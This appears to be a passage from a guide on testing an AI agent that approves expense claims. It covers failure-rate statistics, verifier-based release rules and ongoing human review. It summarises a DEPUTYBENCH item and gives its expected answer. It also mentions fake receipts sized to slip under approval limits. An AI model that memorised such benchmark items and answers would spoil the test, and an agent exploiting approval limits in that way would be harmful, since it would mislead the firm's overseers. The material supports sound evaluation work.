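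The number of calls also depends on the method. One item in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) requires an agent to file an expense claim for a traveller, and one agent was still working through the website at step 139. *CUAWright* (2026) describes an agent that attempted the same item by writing two short programs, one to open emails and one to search the bank account, instead of clicking through the emails and the account.

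The opposite mistake is to count a month of claims as one unit. At a 2% failure rate, the chance that the agent handles all 900 small claims correctly is about 1 in 79 million, so it would fail every month. Even at a 0.1% failure rate, it would fail in about 59% of months. The firm would also get only twelve results a year, too few to tell a good agent from a slightly worse one.

### The nearest benchmark item

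Several benchmarks contain expense work, but most of the items differ from the firm's task in the amount of work or the agent's role. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), the agent enters a single hotel receipt of 4 to 23 lines into accounting software, which is only part of a claim. In the *OSWorld 2.0* item, the agent makes the claim instead of judging it. In an item from *AutoDataBench* (2026), the agent works through a company's whole queue of supplier accounts for the day, and its instructions forbid clarifying questions, whereas the firm's agent is supposed to ask for what is missing.

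*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match. Its benchmark simulates a company with 11 specialised agents. In 80 of its 300 tasks, agents for finance, legal matters or procurement read a request, decide whether to approve it, reject it, or require documents or prior approval, and cite the rules behind the decision. The best model got 80% of these right. Another 20 tasks string several approvals together, and the best score on those was 40%, or 8 tasks.

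The firm's list of differences might look like this:

- The benchmark's agents make no payment, so they cannot pay the wrong amount or the wrong person.
- Software builds each case from known rules, so there is always a definite answer. A real claim for "client gift, £45" may not have one.
- The agents read a tidy form, while the firm's agent reads photographs of crumpled receipts.
- An agent can point out that a document is missing, but no employee then sends the wrong one.
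- Only 42 of the benchmark's 290 rules concern finance.
- The scores are for models from May 2026 or earlier.

Some of these differences make the benchmark easier than the firm's work and others make it harder, so the 80% could be too high or too low. The figure still suggests that the firm should test the agent before letting it pay anyone.

### How many cases are enough

The firm draws a random sample of small claims, and an experienced member of the finance team decides each one afresh, without seeing what the agent did. Suppose first that she finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

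(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

It takes about 300 cases with no failures to support the conclusion that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a rate below 0.1%. If an expert spends four minutes on each case, 300 cases take 20 hours and 3,000 take 200 hours.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommended this rule to surgeons who had operated on a series of more than 30 patients without a disaster. Statistics software may give a slightly higher figure. GraphPad explains that its program's "95%" upper limit for zero events is really a 97.5% limit, which for 300 clean cases would be about 1.2% instead of 1%.

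Now take the sample with 6 failures in 300. The observed failure rate is 2%, and a good way to get a 95% interval around it is Wilson's formula:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, 0.02, n is 300, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. With 900 small claims a month, the firm should expect about 18 bad ones, but anywhere from 8 to 39 would be consistent with the test.

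The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 0.4% to 3.6%, and that upper limit is too low. With no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated benchmarks with known true rates. With 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. Wilson's formula and a simple Bayesian method performed well.

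A few failures don't rule out a low failure rate, but the firm needs more cases to establish one. To support a rate below 1%, it needs about 300 cases with no failures, 475 with one, 630 with two and 1,180 with six. It has to fix the number of cases in advance, because the bound doesn't hold if it keeps sampling until the figures look good.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose 300 clean claims came from 60 business trips, five from each, and the agent always gets all the claims from a trip right or all of them wrong. The firm then has 60 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 5%. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals which ignore this kind of clustering are too narrow.

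Finally, a clean record is weaker evidence when the person checking can miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from "zero events". If the firm's expert notices only 65% of bad claims, 300 apparently clean cases support a bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate.

### Why last year's claims may mislead

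All of these bounds assume that future claims resemble the sample, but expense fraud can change quickly. AppZen, which sells software that checks expenses, found that the AI-generated share of the fraudulent documents it flagged rose from zero in March 2025 to about 14% that September (ICAEW, 2025) and 70.8% by mid-May 2026 (PYMNTS, *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*, 2026). An agent that passed a test on claims from 2024 would not have been tested on such documents.

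The AI-generated fake receipts averaged about $100, compared with $182 for older fakes made from templates. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's co-founder says the amounts are "deliberately sized" to stay under automatic approval limits, though fakes are still a tiny share of all receipts. AppZen has a product to sell, and its figures cover only the fakes it caught, but people who submit fake receipts have an obvious incentive to stay under the limit. The firm's employees may submit more fake claims below £500 once they learn that nobody checks them.

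The sample can be misleading even if everyone is honest. For example, the firm may open an office in Japan, or the sales team may spend November at trade fairs. If the firm saves time by using the finance team's old decisions as the correct answers, it will mark the agent wrong whenever the agent gets right something the team got wrong. Even a careful expert can have the same problem with fake receipts, since a good fake looks real. The expert should therefore compare receipts with card records, as PYMNTS recommends.

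### Choosing what to release without review

The firm can compare the cost of a review with the harm it prevents. Suppose a review costs £2 of someone's time, an average bad claim costs the firm £60, and the reviewer catches 65% of bad claims. Reviewing every small claim pays for itself only if the failure rate is above 2/(0.65 × 60), or about 5.1%. Even the top of the interval for the failure rate, 4.3%, is below that. For claims between £200 and £500, where a mistake might cost £250, the break-even rate is about 1.2%. If the agent fails on 2% of those as well, the finance manager should probably see every claim above £200.

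Reviewing the claims that the agent is most likely to have got wrong would be better than sorting claims by amount, which is crude. The firm could have a second model score each decision, then release the high-scoring ones without human review. But it has to know how often high-scoring decisions are correct.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) develops a method for finding a system's unit task. One model answers a question, and a second model, the verifier, scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. If the score is too low, the first model tries again. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. The system releases the first answer that reaches the minimum score within the allowed attempts, and an expert handles every other question.

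Before anyone relies on the system, it runs on pilot questions, each with a randomly chosen minimum score. An expert judges whether the first answer to reach that score is right. For each candidate rule, the method calculates the probability of seeing as few errors as were found, or fewer, if the rule's true error rate were at the limit, here 5%. For example, if one of 120 released answers were wrong, that probability would be about 1.6%.

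That would normally be convincing, but Cho and Sun test 30 rules at once, so a bad one could pass by luck. Their method therefore requires stronger evidence for each rule, and the one in this example would narrowly fail. Of the rules that pass, the method picks the one that releases the most answers. If none passes, experts handle everything. Cho and Sun prove that, with at least 90% probability, the rule it picks has an error rate of at most 5% among released answers.

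They tried it on 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports, keeping 1,000 aside for the final test. After ten attempts, 11% of the answers were still wrong, so releasing everything was not an option. They compared their method with a simpler one that relies on the verifier alone and releases an answer after several high scores in a row:

| How the release rule was set | Answers released without review | Errors among them |
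| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 expert evaluations | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 expert evaluations | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 expert evaluations | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

The first three rows are averages over 30 repetitions, so they don't show the individual results. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved no rule at all in 27 of the 30. With 5,000, it approved the same rule in 29 of them, which was to release any answer that gets one perfect score within ten attempts. That rule released 25% of the answers throughout. The extra evaluations supplied enough evidence that the rule was safe to use, but didn't improve the rule or the AI system.

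The number of evaluations needed depends heavily on the margin between the true error rate and the limit. In a simulation with a 10% limit, Cho and Sun needed 600 evaluations when the true rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%. They also prove that any method needs roughly four times as many evaluations when the margin is halved. On a harder set of financial questions, 800 evaluations were never enough to approve a rule at the 5% limit.

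The "expert evaluations" in the case study involved no experts. They were comparisons with the benchmark's answers, which the researchers had corrected, so they don't reflect real experts' mistakes and disagreements. The proof also assumes that the models stay fixed and that new questions come from the same source as the pilot ones. A 5% limit is loose for payments. The invented firm's agent fails on only about 2% of small claims, so the firm would want a limit well below that and would have to pay for more evaluations to support it.

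### When to start again

A new model or a new receipt reader can change the failure rate. The firm should keep its 300 marked claims and run them through the new version before using it to pay anyone. It should also add some fresh claims each time, because whoever adjusts the agent will eventually tune it to the old ones.

When a policy changes, some of the stored answers become wrong too. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) has an item in which an agent could easily miss such a change. A supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of $86,400 if it is within her limit. The table the agent is likely to open first gives the limit as $100,000, but a later notice cut it to $50,000, effective four days before the request. The agent should register the payment and refer it to the finance manager. An agent tested only on last month's cases could have a perfect record and still approve this payment.

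The human checks can also change, so the firm should start again from the first step and not only rerun the test. If the finance manager's workload doubles and she begins to approve large claims without opening the receipts, those claims no longer get a final review, although the log looks the same.

Some changes come without warning, so the firm might also have an expert read 25 random small claims every month. Three or more failures would be alarming, since at the old 2% failure rate that many would occur in only about 1% of months. But if the rate rose to 10%, the sample would contain three or more failures only 46% of the time, so the firm could go a month or two without noticing.
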